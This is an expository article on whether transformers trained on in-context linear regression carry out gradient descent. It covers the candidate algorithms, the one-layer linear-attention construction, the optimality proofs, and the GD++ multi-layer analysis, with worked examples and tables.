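# Do transformers trained on regression tasks learn gradient descent?

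## The regression task and the candidate algorithms

In-context learning is a neural network's ability to improve its predictions from examples in its input while its trained weights stay fixed. It drew wide attention in 2020 with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A user could type a few French words with their English translations, add one more French word, and get its translation back. GPT-3 is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. In language tasks, it is hard to establish what a transformer computes during in-context learning, because nobody can write the correct answer to a translation prompt as a formula.

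Since 2022 researchers have therefore studied a much smaller version of the problem. They train a transformer from scratch on numbers. The context is a set of example pairs (x, y), where x is a vector and y a single number, and the query is a new x whose y the model must predict. Each y is the dot product of its x and a hidden weight vector w, so y = w·x. Suppose the context holds x = (1, 0) with y = 1 and x = (0, 2) with y = 2. Only w = (1, 1) fits both examples, so the right prediction for the query (1, 1) is 2. This task is linear regression, and small transformers become very good at it.

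Researchers disagree about how trained transformers solve the regression task. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the network starts from a guess for w and improves it in small steps, each of which lowers the error on the context. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that the network uses a much faster algorithm, similar to Newton's method. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared trained models with several textbook predictors, including ridge regression. A trained network may also follow no textbook algorithm.

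Regression suits the question because both the best possible answer and the candidate algorithms have exact formulas, so researchers can compute what each algorithm would predict for a given context and compare that with the network's output. The task is still not trivial because, as Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the prediction is linear in the query but nonlinear in the context, since the best w depends on all the examples jointly through a matrix inverse.

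### Inside a transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of vectors, called tokens. Researchers write a regression context as tokens in two ways. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) gave each x and each y its own token, in alternation, and padded y with zeros to the length of x. Von Oswald and colleagues mostly joined each pair into a single token (x, y) and put a zero where the query's label would go. With separate tokens, some early layer has to combine each x with its y before any regression can start.

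Each layer adds a vector to each token, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Because layers only add, an intermediate result can stay in some of a token's coordinates until a later layer uses it.

Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. From each token $h_i$ an attention head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, by multiplying the token with three learned matrices. (The query vector is a different thing from the query input of the regression task; the double use of the word is standard.) In softmax attention the update is

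$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + P\sum_j a_{ij}v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j)}{\sum_r \exp(q_i\cdot k_r)},$$

where P is a fourth learned matrix. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, so the head computes an average of the values. In practice most implementations also divide the scores $q_i\cdot k_j$ by the square root of the key length, which keeps their size steady. Linear attention drops the softmax and uses the raw scores:

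$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + P\sum_j (q_i\cdot k_j)\,v_j.$$

The result is a polynomial in the tokens, which makes exact algebra possible.

Softmax and linear attention give different predictions in the two-example context. With the inputs as keys and the labels as values, the query (1, 1) gives scores of 1 and 2. Linear attention multiplies each score by its label and sums the results, 1·1 + 2·2 = 5, which an output factor of 0.2 turns into a prediction of 1. Softmax attention turns the same scores into weights of 0.27 and 0.73 and averages the labels to 1.73. Doubling the query to (2, 2) doubles the linear output, as a linear rule requires, but raises the softmax output only to 1.88. With these keys and values, the softmax output stays between the two labels whatever the query is. A softmax network can still do regression, but less directly.

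A full transformer also has several attention heads running in parallel in each layer. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that follows attention, processes each token separately. It multiplies the token by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which removes the vector's overall scale. A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the model can predict after one example, after two, and so on, in a single forward pass.

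### Training on fresh tasks

Most of the later experiments borrow the recipe of Garg and colleagues. For each prompt they drew a weight vector w with 20 entries from a standard normal distribution, drew the inputs in the same way, and set y = w·x without noise. A 12-layer transformer of the GPT-2 type, with eight heads per layer, then predicted every y in the prompt from the pairs before it. Writing $M_\theta$ for the network with weights θ and $P^i$ for a prompt with i complete pairs and one further input, the training objective was

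$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\left(M_\theta(P^i)-w\cdot x_{i+1}\right)^2\right].$$

Each of the 500,000 training steps used 64 new prompts, for a total of 32 million tasks. To speed up training, Garg and colleagues began with only five of the 20 input coordinates nonzero and 11 pairs per prompt. They then added one nonzero coordinate and two pairs every 2,000 steps until they reached 20 coordinates and 41 pairs. A run took about seven hours on one graphics card, which partly explains the task's popularity.

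Dividing the squared error by 20 gives a model that always answers zero an average score of 1. With k < 20 examples, the context determines w in only k of the 20 directions, so the lowest achievable average error on this scale is 1 − k/20. With 20 or more examples, it is zero.

Garg and colleagues checked whether the network could simply have stored the weight vectors from training and looked up the closest one. Even the best match among 32 million stored vectors would leave an error of about 0.2, while their model's error was below 0.001 with 40 examples. The model must therefore be calculating something from the context.

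Other groups varied the setup. Von Oswald and colleagues mostly used ten examples with ten-dimensional inputs, with each coordinate drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and scored only the prediction for the final query. Akyürek and colleagues worked mainly in eight dimensions and sometimes added random noise to the labels, which changes the correct answer.

### Learning outside and inside the network

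Nobody disputes that an optimizer from the gradient-descent family adjusts the network's weights θ over many tasks during training. The open question is whether the trained network, with θ frozen, also carries out something like gradient descent on w in a single forward pass, for the one task in its context.

Von Oswald and colleagues describe this as learning on two time scales. The slow, outer process shapes θ. The fast, inner process, if there is one, exists only in the activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. A network that has acquired such an inner optimizer through training is called a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019. The training objective does not require an inner optimizer, because it rewards accurate predictions however the network computes them. An inner optimizer also does not have to store an explicit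 copy of w, since it could store only the predictions that w implies.

### The candidate algorithms

The matrix X holds the inputs of a context, one per row, and the vector y holds the labels. The data matrix is $S = X^\top X$. The gradient of the summed loss ½Σ(w·x − y)² at w is $Sw - X^\top y$. Some papers average over the examples instead, which only rescales the step size. The condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of S, leaving out zero eigenvalues when there are too few examples to span all directions. The table gives each method's weight vector and the order of magnitude of the number of steps it needs to shrink the error to a fraction ε.

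| Method | Weight vector | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares (OLS) | $S^{+}X^\top y$ | closed form |
| Ridge regression, penalty λ | $(S+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$ | closed form, or one update per example |
| Gradient descent from $w_0=0$ | $w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta\,(Sw_k-X^\top y)$ | κ · log(1/ε) |
| Preconditioned gradient descent | $w_{k+1}=w_k-P_k\,(Sw_k-X^\top y)$ | as above, with the κ of $PS$ (fixed P) |
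| Iterative Newton | $w_k=M_kX^\top y,\quad M_{k+1}=2M_k-M_kSM_k$ | log κ + log log(1/ε) |

OLS is the weight vector with the smallest squared error on the context. $S^{+}$ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists and otherwise gives the shortest of the weight vectors that tie for the smallest error. No predictor can beat OLS in the noiseless set-up of Garg and colleagues.

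When the labels are noisy, the best predictor is ridge regression rather than OLS. If the entries of w and the noise are normal with variances τ² and σ², ridge regression with penalty λ = σ²/τ² has the lowest expected error. As the noise goes to zero, this becomes OLS. The training distribution alone therefore determines the best prediction, and any network that minimizes its training loss well enough will make predictions close to those of OLS or ridge. Such a match shows which function the network computes, but not which algorithm it uses. Even the matrix inverse in these solutions can be computed in several ways. The Sherman–Morrison formula, for example, adds the examples one at a time, so it needs one update per example, however large κ is.

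The essay *Why Momentum Really Works* derives an exact solution for gradient descent on this loss by treating each eigenvector of S separately. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − ηs. Convergence requires ηs to lie between 0 and 2 for every eigenvalue, so the largest eigenvalue limits the step size, and the error shrinks slowly along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The best fixed step size is 2/(s_min + s_max), which multiplies the error in the slowest direction by (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) per step.

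For κ = 100, this means 346 steps to reduce the error to a thousandth of its initial value. A 12-layer network that took one such step per layer would leave 79% of the error in the slowest direction. Condition numbers well above 1 are hard to avoid because a context is a small sample. Even when inputs come equally from all directions, random-matrix theory predicts a κ of roughly 30 for 40 examples in 20 dimensions.

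Preconditioning multiplies the gradient by a matrix $P$ before each step. With $P = S^{-1}$, a single step reaches the OLS solution. But $S$ differs from context to context, and in the linear transformers that *Context Collapse* (2026) analyses, training fixes one $P$ per layer for all contexts. A fixed $P$ helps when all contexts are stretched in the same directions, but does little when those directions vary at random. Fu and colleagues add that even a preconditioned method shrinks the error by only a roughly constant factor per step.

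Iterative Newton, also known as the Newton–Schulz method, repeatedly updates an estimate $M_k$ of the inverse of S. In *An Improved Newton Iteration for the Generalized Inverse of a Matrix*, Pan and Schreiber explain that the method is fast because each step squares the remaining error, so an error of 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. If the estimate starts at $M_0 = \eta I$, their series expansion implies that k Newton steps give exactly the weight vector that gradient descent with step size η reaches after $2^k$ steps. For κ = 100, Newton therefore needs nine steps where gradient descent needs 346.

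Fu and colleagues start from $M_0 = \alpha S$ instead, which takes some extra steps but keeps the estimate at zero in directions that the context does not cover. α must be strictly less than 2 divided by the square of the largest eigenvalue of $S$. Their paper gives α as exactly this limit, where the method fails in the direction of the largest eigenvalue.

### The same two examples under each method

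For the context x = (1, 0), y = 1 and x = (0, 2), y = 2, the matrix S is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, so κ = 4, and $X^\top y$ = (1, 4). The first gradient step with η = 0.2 gives 0.2 · (1, 4) = (0.2, 0.8). The gradient at this point is (−0.8, −0.8), so the second step gives (0.36, 0.96).

| Method | Weight vector | Prediction for (1, 1) | Prediction for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | (1, 1) | 2.00 | 0.00 |
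| Ridge, penalty 1 | (0.5, 0.8) | 1.30 | −0.30 |
| Gradient descent, 1 step | (0.2, 0.8) | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Gradient descent, 2 steps; Newton, 1 step | (0.36, 0.96) | 1.32 | −0.60 |
| Gradient descent, 4 steps; Newton, 2 steps | (0.59, 1.00) | 1.59 | −0.41 |
| Gradient descent, 8 steps; Newton, 3 steps | (0.83, 1.00) | 1.83 | −0.17 |
| Preconditioned, P = diag(1, ¼), 1 step | (1, 1) | 2.00 | 0.00 |

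The Newton rows start from $M_0 = 0.2I$. The second coordinate, with eigenvalue 4, is nearly right after two gradient steps, while the first is still at 0.83 after eight.

Ridge regression and two steps of gradient descent give nearly the same prediction for the query (1, 1), 1.30 and 1.32 respectively, but very different predictions for (1, −1). Because a single query can miss such differences, researchers compare a network with a candidate algorithm on many queries for the same context. They often also fit a linear model to the network's answers, which gives the induced weight vector. The closeness on (1, 1) is partly expected, because ridge regression and gradient descent that stops early both keep the weights small along directions with small eigenvalues and so tend to give similar results.

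The preconditioner in the last row works so well only because it was made for this context. Suppose the coordinates swap roles, so that the inputs are (2, 0) and (0, 1) and the labels are 2 and 1. The right answer is still (1, 1), but one step with the old P gives (4, 0.25), and further steps move the first coordinate further from 1.

### What a transformer can run and what training finds

Researchers have constructed transformer weights that implement each of these algorithms, either in full or one step at a time. Akyürek and colleagues did this for a gradient step on one example and for one Sherman–Morrison update. Von Oswald and colleagues implemented a gradient step on the whole context with one layer of linear attention. *Context Collapse* proves that a linear transformer with L layers and suitably sparse weights performs L steps of preconditioned gradient descent. Fu and colleagues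 need k + 8 layers for k Newton iterations, though their proof replaces the softmax with a different function and drops the causal mask. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) implements one Newton step with two linear attention layers of two heads each.

A transformer can be constructed to implement each candidate algorithm, so the existence of a construction is not evidence that training produces any particular one. Akyürek and colleagues make this point about their own proofs, which bound the size sufficient to implement an algorithm but leave open whether training would find it. Zhao also distinguishes what a network can express from what it learns.

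A known construction shows only that a network of a certain size is enough to implement an algorithm. A more compact construction may exist, and training may find it, so a network that looks too small for an algorithm could still be running it. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) comes close to ruling out an algorithm because of the network's size. The paper reports a small transformer whose test error on straight-line fits is about that of four gradient steps with a well-chosen step size, and remarks that the network seems too simple for four steps under a known construction. That is a reasonable hint that the network does not take four gradient steps, but it does not rule them out.

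## One layer of linear attention

The case for gradient descent is strongest for a network with a single head of linear attention, no MLP and no further layers. In the two-example context above, linear attention with an output factor of 0.2 and one gradient step with η = 0.2 both predicted 1 for the query (1, 1). A gradient step from w = 0 gives w = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so its prediction for a query x is η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x). Linear attention computes the same sum when it weights each label by its raw score, which is why the two predictions match.

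### The construction

Von Oswald and colleagues generalized this to a gradient step from any starting vector $w_0$. Their tokens are the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and for one-dimensional labels their matrices are

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix} I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\ w_0^\top&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\eta I.$$

(They average the loss over the n examples and therefore write η/n in place of η.) The keys and query vectors are then simply the inputs, and the value of example i is $w_0\cdot x_i-y_i$, the error that $w_0$ makes on it. The layer changes the label entry of token j to

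$$y_j+\eta\sum_i (w_0\cdot x_i-y_i)(x_i\cdot x_j)=y_j-\Delta w\cdot x_j,\qquad \Delta w=-\eta\,(Sw_0-X^\top y).$$

Here $\Delta w$ is exactly one gradient step. If the query's label entry starts at $-w_0\cdot x$, the layer changes it to $-(w_0+\Delta w)\cdot x$ without storing $w$ itself, and flipping the sign gives the prediction after the step. The usual prompt format sets this entry to zero at the start, which corresponds to $w_0=0$.

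### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training arrives at these weights by training a single layer on their usual task of ten examples with ten-dimensional uniform inputs, without label noise. They compared it with the built layer, setting $w_0=0$ and choosing the step size by a line search over 10,000 tasks.

On this task, OLS makes no error, but the best single gradient step leaves about half the squared error of always predicting zero. A trained layer that matches this step is therefore a poor regressor and is clearly distinguishable from OLS.

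On 10,000 validation tasks, von Oswald and colleagues measured the distance between the two layers' predictions and compared their sensitivities, the derivatives of the predictions with respect to the query input. Both predictors are linear in the query, so the sensitivity is the induced weight vector, and comparing sensitivities compares the predictions for every possible query. The cosine similarity of the two vectors was close to one, the distances were close to zero, and the losses were the same. The researchers had not expected exact agreement, since a trained layer could encode a nonzero starting vector in its weights.

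Two layers can agree in their outputs and still compute them differently, so the next comparison was between the weights. Here only matrix products are comparable. The layer's update can be written as

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + (PW_V)\Big(\sum_i h_ih_i^\top\Big)(W_K^\top W_Q)\,h_j,$$

in which the four matrices occur only in two pairs. Multiplying $W_K$ by any invertible matrix and $W_Q$ by the inverse of its transpose changes every entry of both, but leaves the output as it was. A trained $W_K$ can thus look nothing like the built one in a layer that does exactly the same thing. Even the products have one remaining freedom, because a factor can move from one product to the other.

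Von Oswald and colleagues removed this last freedom by dividing the trained $W_K^\top W_Q$ by the mean of its diagonal and multiplying $PW_V$ by the same number. Afterwards, the trained products looked like the built ones. The researchers then averaged the trained and built products entry by entry, and the averaged layer had the same loss as both originals. An average of two unrelated solutions would usually perform worse than either, so this is good evidence that training had found the same solution.

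They also changed the data. Multiplying the hidden w by a factor α is a weak test, because it multiplies the errors of every predictor that is linear in the labels, including OLS, by α. Rescaling the inputs is more informative. If all inputs double, the right answer doubles, but the one-step prediction grows eightfold because the label, the example's input and the query each contribute a factor of two. OLS does not have this problem. The trained layer's loss rose together with that of gradient descent, so the two share this failure. The two also behaved alike on normal, exponential and Laplace inputs, none of which had occurred in training.

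In the last test, the researchers applied the trained layer repeatedly, although it had learned to make only one update. Both the trained layer and gradient descent diverged quickly. When the researchers multiplied each update by a damping factor of 0.75, both losses fell steadily and identically over 50 steps. Damping helps because the best step size for a single update is η ≈ 0.15, and repeated steps of that size diverge whenever the largest eigenvalue of S exceeds about 13, as it does in some contexts. Damping raises this limit to nearly 18.

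These tests are not independent, because a layer whose weight products match the construction must also pass the others. The weight comparison therefore provides most of the evidence. The result has also held in related settings. *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives each example two input vectors instead of one, and the trained layer and the constructed gradient step were still nearly indistinguishable on held-out tasks.

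### Why training ends there

Three papers from 2023 explain the match mathematically. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues) and *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma) work out which weights minimize the training loss. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett) proves that training can reach such a minimum. All three assume Gaussian data and average the loss over infinitely many tasks.

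| Paper | Inputs | Task vector w | Label noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahn and colleagues | N(0, Σ) | N(0, I) | none | a preconditioned gradient step is a global minimum |
| Mahankali and colleagues | N(0, I) | N(0, I) | Gaussian | every global minimum computes one plain gradient step |
| Mahankali and colleagues | N(0, Σ) | N(0, Σ⁻¹) | Gaussian | the same, with preconditioner Σ⁻¹ |
| Zhang, Frei and Bartlett | N(0, Σ) | N(0, I) | none | training from suitable starting weights reaches a global minimum |

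The proof by Mahankali and colleagues shows why a gradient step minimizes the training loss. The layer's prediction depends on the context only through the sum of $h_ih_i^\top$ over the examples, whose entries are built from the products $x_ix_i^\top$, $y_ix_i$ and $y_i^2$. The induced weight vector is some linear combination of these. For inputs without a preferred direction, the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the induced weight vector and the ridge solution. The layer cannot reach the ridge solution, which requires a matrix inverse, so the loss is lowest for the combination that comes closest on average.

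Symmetry narrows the choice. Reversing the sign of w and of the noise reverses every label and also the ridge solution, but it leaves $x_ix_i^\top$ and $y_i^2$ as they were. Those terms are equally likely to push in the right and the wrong direction, so they cannot help. That leaves Σ yᵢxᵢ. Since the data look the same from every direction, the layer gains nothing by rotating this vector or stretching it along one axis, and can only choose its length. The result is η Σ yᵢxᵢ, one gradient step from zero. Mahankali and colleagues give η as a ratio of two averages, which for n examples in d dimensions with noise variance σ² works out to

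$$\eta=\frac{1}{n+d+1+\sigma^2}.$$

Without noise, the best layer leaves a fraction (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the error, where n is the number of examples and d is the dimension. For 40 examples in 20 dimensions, this is 34%, while OLS would leave no error.

Von Oswald and colleagues used uniform rather than Gaussian inputs in their experiments, but the argument still holds. It uses rotations only to show that two averaged matrices are multiples of the identity. Swapping coordinates and flipping their signs is enough to show this, and neither operation changes the uniform distribution.

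Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear targets with nonlinear ones, such as random neural networks of any depth. As long as the distribution of targets has the same symmetries, the best layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression loss, even though linear regression is the wrong model. They attribute this to the architecture, which prevents the layer from using richer structure in the labels. This is a reason for caution about the single-layer result, since the gradient step reflects what one layer can compute at least as much as what the task requires.

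A theorem about the loss's minima does not guarantee that training reaches one, because the loss is not convex in the weights. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett studied training on a layer that merges $PW_V$ into one matrix and $W_K^\top W_Q$ into another. They showed that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, converges to a global minimum on this layer if the starting weights are small enough and have a particular form.

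The required form is restrictive, though. At the start, $PW_V$ is zero except for the entry that maps labels to labels, and $W_K^\top W_Q$ is zero except for the block that compares inputs with inputs. Any layer of this form already computes a preconditioned gradient step, and the sign symmetry described above keeps the other relevant entries at zero throughout training. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) also notes that, with some parameters fixed at zero, one layer of linear attention can represent exactly the same functions as one gradient step with a matrix step size. So the convergence theorem shows that training finds the best preconditioner, but not that training leads to gradient descent rather than some other algorithm.

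Mahankali and colleagues allowed arbitrary weights and still found that every minimum implements a gradient step. Von Oswald and colleagues reached the same solution in practice by training with the Adam optimizer from small initial weights. Together, the results explain this model about as completely as any trained transformer has been explained.

### How the data shape the preconditioner

If the inputs have covariance Σ with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, the best preconditioner found by Ahn and colleagues has the same eigenvectors as Σ. For a loss averaged over the n examples, its eigenvalues are

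$$p_i=\frac{1}{\left(1+\frac1n\right)\lambda_i+\frac1n\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

For two dimensions with input variances of 4 and 1, the formula gives the following step sizes. The last two columns show $p_i\lambda_i$, the average fraction of the corresponding component of w that a single step recovers.

| Examples n | Step size, variance 4 | Step size, variance 1 | Recovered, variance 4 | Recovered, variance 1 |
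|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 47% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 82% | 63% |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 98% | 94% |
| unlimited | 0.25 | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

With many examples, the preconditioner approaches Σ⁻¹, which cancels the stretching of the inputs. With few examples, the data matrix of a context can differ a lot from its average, and applying Σ⁻¹ in full would amplify these chance differences. The term with the sum of the eigenvalues then shortens the steps and makes them more equal across directions. Ahn and colleagues compare this term to a regularizer whose strength depends on the amount of data.

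The best preconditioner also depends on the distribution of tasks. When w is drawn from N(0, Σ⁻¹), as in the second result of Mahankali and colleagues, the best preconditioner is proportional to Σ⁻¹ at every context length n, and only the step size depends on n.

Training sets all of this once, to suit the context length and inputs used in training. In Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's set-up, a layer trained on contexts of ten examples in ten dimensions has a step size of 1/2.1 on the averaged loss. Even with a million examples at test time, it would predict only 48% of the right value. In general, they show that the excess error falls as 1/M with the number M of examples in the test context and as 1/N² with the number N in the training context, and that a long test context cannot make up for a short training context.

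Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that the layer tolerates new kinds of labels, and also new kinds of queries if the context is long, but not a new input covariance. If training used covariance Σ and the test inputs have covariance Σ′, the prediction in a long context approaches $x^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma'w$ instead of the correct answer, $x^\top w$. Training on prompts with varying covariances did not fix this. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) similarly proves that when the structure of the inputs varies randomly between prompts, the prediction of a single layer with any fixed weights has zero probability of converging to the right answer as the context grows. One gradient step with a fixed matrix would fail in the same way, so although these failures show the layer's limits as a regressor, they are consistent with describing it as gradient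 descent.

### Task vectors with a non-zero mean

The results so far all assume that the task vectors average to zero. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett dropped this assumption in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) and drew w from a normal distribution with mean β. Because the tasks share this mean, a good learner should start from β and use the context only to correct it. The best possible predictor in this setting is ridge regression that shrinks toward β instead of zero.

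A single attention layer cannot implement a gradient step that starts from β. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, a step from $w_0$ requires $-w_0\cdot x$ in the query's label entry before the layer runs, and the prompt has a zero there. The value matrix can store $w_0$ and use it to compute errors on the context, but attention cannot add the term $w_0\cdot x$ for the query. For example, if every context token is zero, attention returns zero whatever its weights, while a gradient step that starts from β predicts β·x.

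Zhang, Wu and Bartlett compared the layer with a linear transformer block, which adds an MLP without its nonlinearity after the attention. They proved that the attention layer's lowest achievable error exceeds that of the block by at least

$$\frac{2}{3(M+1)}\,\beta^\top\Sigma\,\beta,$$

where M is the number of examples and Σ the input covariance. For 40 noiseless examples in 20 dimensions, with unit variances and every entry of β equal to 10, the block's lowest error is 6.9 and the attention layer's is at least 32.5 higher. The gap closes as the context grows, because a gradient step from zero also finds the right w given enough data.

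They also trained six-layer GPT-2 models on this distribution and found the same pattern, although the theorem does not cover models with softmax attention or multiple layers.

| Mean of the task vectors | Loss with MLPs | Loss without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 in every entry | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| 10 in every entry | 0.013 | 8.871 |

The MLP helps because the query's token still contains x. One row of the MLP can compute β·x and add it to the label entry. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett proved that every optimal block computes one preconditioned gradient step starting from β. Their convergence proof covers only gradient flow applied directly to β and the preconditioner, not to the block's own weight matrices. A later version of *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* credits the improvement to the MLP and the skip connection together, since the skip connection carries x past the attention.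 It also reports that adding a constant entry of 1 to each token does not let the attention layer recover this step.

Adding attention heads does not solve the problem either, according to *The Initialization Determines Whether In-Context Learning Is Gradient Descent* (Xie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also presented at a NeurIPS workshop. The paper proves that d + 1 linear heads can represent everything that any larger number can. In its experiments, the error stopped improving at d + 1 heads and stayed above the error of one gradient step from the right starting point.

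Another of their theorems is doubtful. They claim that in the limit of infinitely long contexts, the loss of multi-head linear attention has no non-trivial stationary point unless the mean is zero, so no choice of weights would minimize it. But in that limit the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ becomes the identity for the inputs they use, and one gradient descent step of size 1 from zero on the averaged loss predicts every label exactly. The error and the gradient of the loss are then both zero, so the weights that implement this step are a stationary point. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett likewise put the attention layer's disadvantage at no more than order 1/M. The failure is real for contexts of ordinary length, but there is no good reason to think it persists as contexts grow without limit.

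Xie and colleagues propose a smaller remedy than an MLP. They put a trainable initial guess, v·x, into the query's label entry and train the vector v together with the attention weights. If v equals the mean of the task vectors, a single head computes one gradient step from that mean. They proved that this solution is a stationary point in the limit of long contexts, and conjectured, but did not prove, that it is the global minimum. In their experiments, the model with the trainable guess matched one-step gradient descent.

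## Several layers of linear attention

A stack of L layers, each with the weights of the one-step construction, takes L plain gradient steps. But when von Oswald and colleagues trained L-layer stacks, the networks reached a lower loss than L plain steps with tuned step sizes, because a linear attention layer can change the inputs x as well as the labels.

### GD++

The one-step construction leaves the input entries of every token as they were. Von Oswald and colleagues extended it by filling in two blocks that had no effect before:

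$$W_V=\begin{pmatrix} I&0\\ w_0^\top&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}-\gamma I&0\\0&\eta\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same attention head now takes its gradient step on the labels and also replaces each input by

$$x_j-\gamma\sum_i x_i\,(x_i\cdot x_j)=(I-\gamma S)\,x_j.$$

They named the combined update GD++. It multiplies the query by the same matrix as the example inputs, so the labels remain a linear function of the inputs, and the next layer's problem is again linear regression. The data matrix for that problem is $(I-\gamma S)S(I-\gamma S)$, which has the same eigenvectors as S, but each eigenvalue λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)². With a suitable γ, large eigenvalues shrink much more than small ones, so the condition number falls.

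In the two-example context, S has eigenvalues 1 and 4. With γ = 0.1, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) become (0.9, 0) and (0, 1.2), and the query (1, 1) becomes (0.9, 0.6). The eigenvalues become 0.81 and 1.44, so the condition number drops from 4 to about 1.8. Meanwhile, the first gradient step, taken on the original inputs with η = 0.2, predicts 1 for the query, whose correct label is 2, and leaves errors of 0.8 and 0.4 on the two example labels. The best fixed step size for the new eigenvalues is 0.89, and a second step of that size raises the prediction to 1.83. On the original inputs, the best fixed step size is 0.4, and a second step of that size raises the prediction to only 1.64.

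Only later layers use the changed inputs, so a single trained layer matches plain gradient descent, and the γ of the last layer in a stack has no effect on the prediction.

Over many layers the gain is large. The function λ(1 − γλ)² peaks at λ = 1/(3γ), so suppose each layer sets γ = 1/(3λ_max), where λ_max is its largest eigenvalue. That eigenvalue then shrinks to 4/9 of its value while very small ones barely change, so the condition number falls by a factor of up to 2.25 per layer. Once the eigenvalues are close together, a relative gap of δ between them becomes about ¾δ², because the function is flat at its peak. For κ = 100 and a step size of one over the largest eigenvalue, nine layers reduce the error in the slowest direction to less than a thousandth, which matches Newton's method.

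Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues proved the general result in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) that, with the right settings, GD++ needs on the order of log κ + log log(1/ε) steps, as Newton's method does. GD++ also achieves this rate compactly, with one head and tokens of width d + 1, whereas the construction in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* uses layers of width 4d for a Newton step.

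The settings depend on the range of the eigenvalues, and each layer of a trained network has to use the same γ for every context. If some context has an eigenvalue of exactly 1/γ, the layer deletes that direction from the inputs and later layers cannot recover it. GD++ still adapts to its data, unlike a fixed preconditioner, because the matrix I − γS depends on the context.

### How fast the polynomial degree grows

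The advantage of depth applies to linear attention generally, not only to GD++. A linear attention layer multiplies three tokens together, so its output is a polynomial of degree 3 in the tokens. The next layer multiplies three such polynomials, which gives degree 9, and L layers can reach degree $3^L$, as GD++ does.

Plain gradient steps raise the degree much more slowly. After L steps from zero, w is a combination of $X^\top y$, $SX^\top y$, and so on up to $S^{L-1}X^\top y$, so the prediction has degree 2L + 1.

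The polynomial's degree limits how accurate the predictions can be. Suppose the data are Gaussian and noiseless, there are as many examples as dimensions, and the polynomial has the same coefficients for every context. When the dimension is large, random-matrix theory gives the smallest fraction of the error that such a predictor can leave.

| Layers or steps | Degree, attention layers | Degree, plain gradient steps | Least error left, attention degree | Least error left, plain steps |
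|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 20% | 33% |
| 3 | 27 | 7 | 7% | 25% |
| 5 | 243 | 11 | 0.8% | 17% |

Five attention layers can thus reach the same polynomial degree as 121 steps of plain gradient descent. These are only bounds, since GD++ has just two adjustable numbers per layer and cannot freely choose every coefficient of such a long polynomial. But they show that the number of layers is a poor guide to how many gradient steps a network could be matching.

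### Two-step and five-layer networks

Von Oswald and colleagues first trained a recurrent network that applies one linear attention layer twice, with the same weights. Early in training, its predictions resembled two steps of plain gradient descent. The resemblance weakened as the network began to outperform plain gradient descent. By the end of training, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with two steps of GD++, for which the researchers had tuned one η and one γ. The network and GD++ also had similar losses on rescaled inputs and on input distributions not used in training. Averaging the trained weight products with those of the GD++ construction, after the same rescaling as for a single layer, again gave a working network.

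The researchers could also read γ directly from the weights. For contexts of 10, 25, 50 and 100 examples, the trained values were 0.179, 0.099, 0.056 and 0.029, so γ falls as the eigenvalues of S grow. With 25 examples, the eigenvalues across 10,000 tasks ranged from 0.097 to 7.7, a ratio of about 80. Inserting γ = 0.099 into λ(1 − γλ)² compresses the range to between 0.095 and 1.5, a ratio of about 16. Condition numbers quickly explode for γ above 0.1, so training had settled just short of the point where the layer starts to delete directions. (These eigenvalues are too small for inputs drawn between −1 and 1, which would give an average of 8.3, so this analysis probably used a narrower range.)

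The next network had five layers with separate weights. To match it, GD++ needed a separate η and γ for each layer, ten tuned numbers in all. Its predictions then agreed almost perfectly with the network's, and the loss was close to zero. But averaging the weights with the simple rescaling now raised the loss, except for some random seeds. The match also became worse on inputs far outside the training range.

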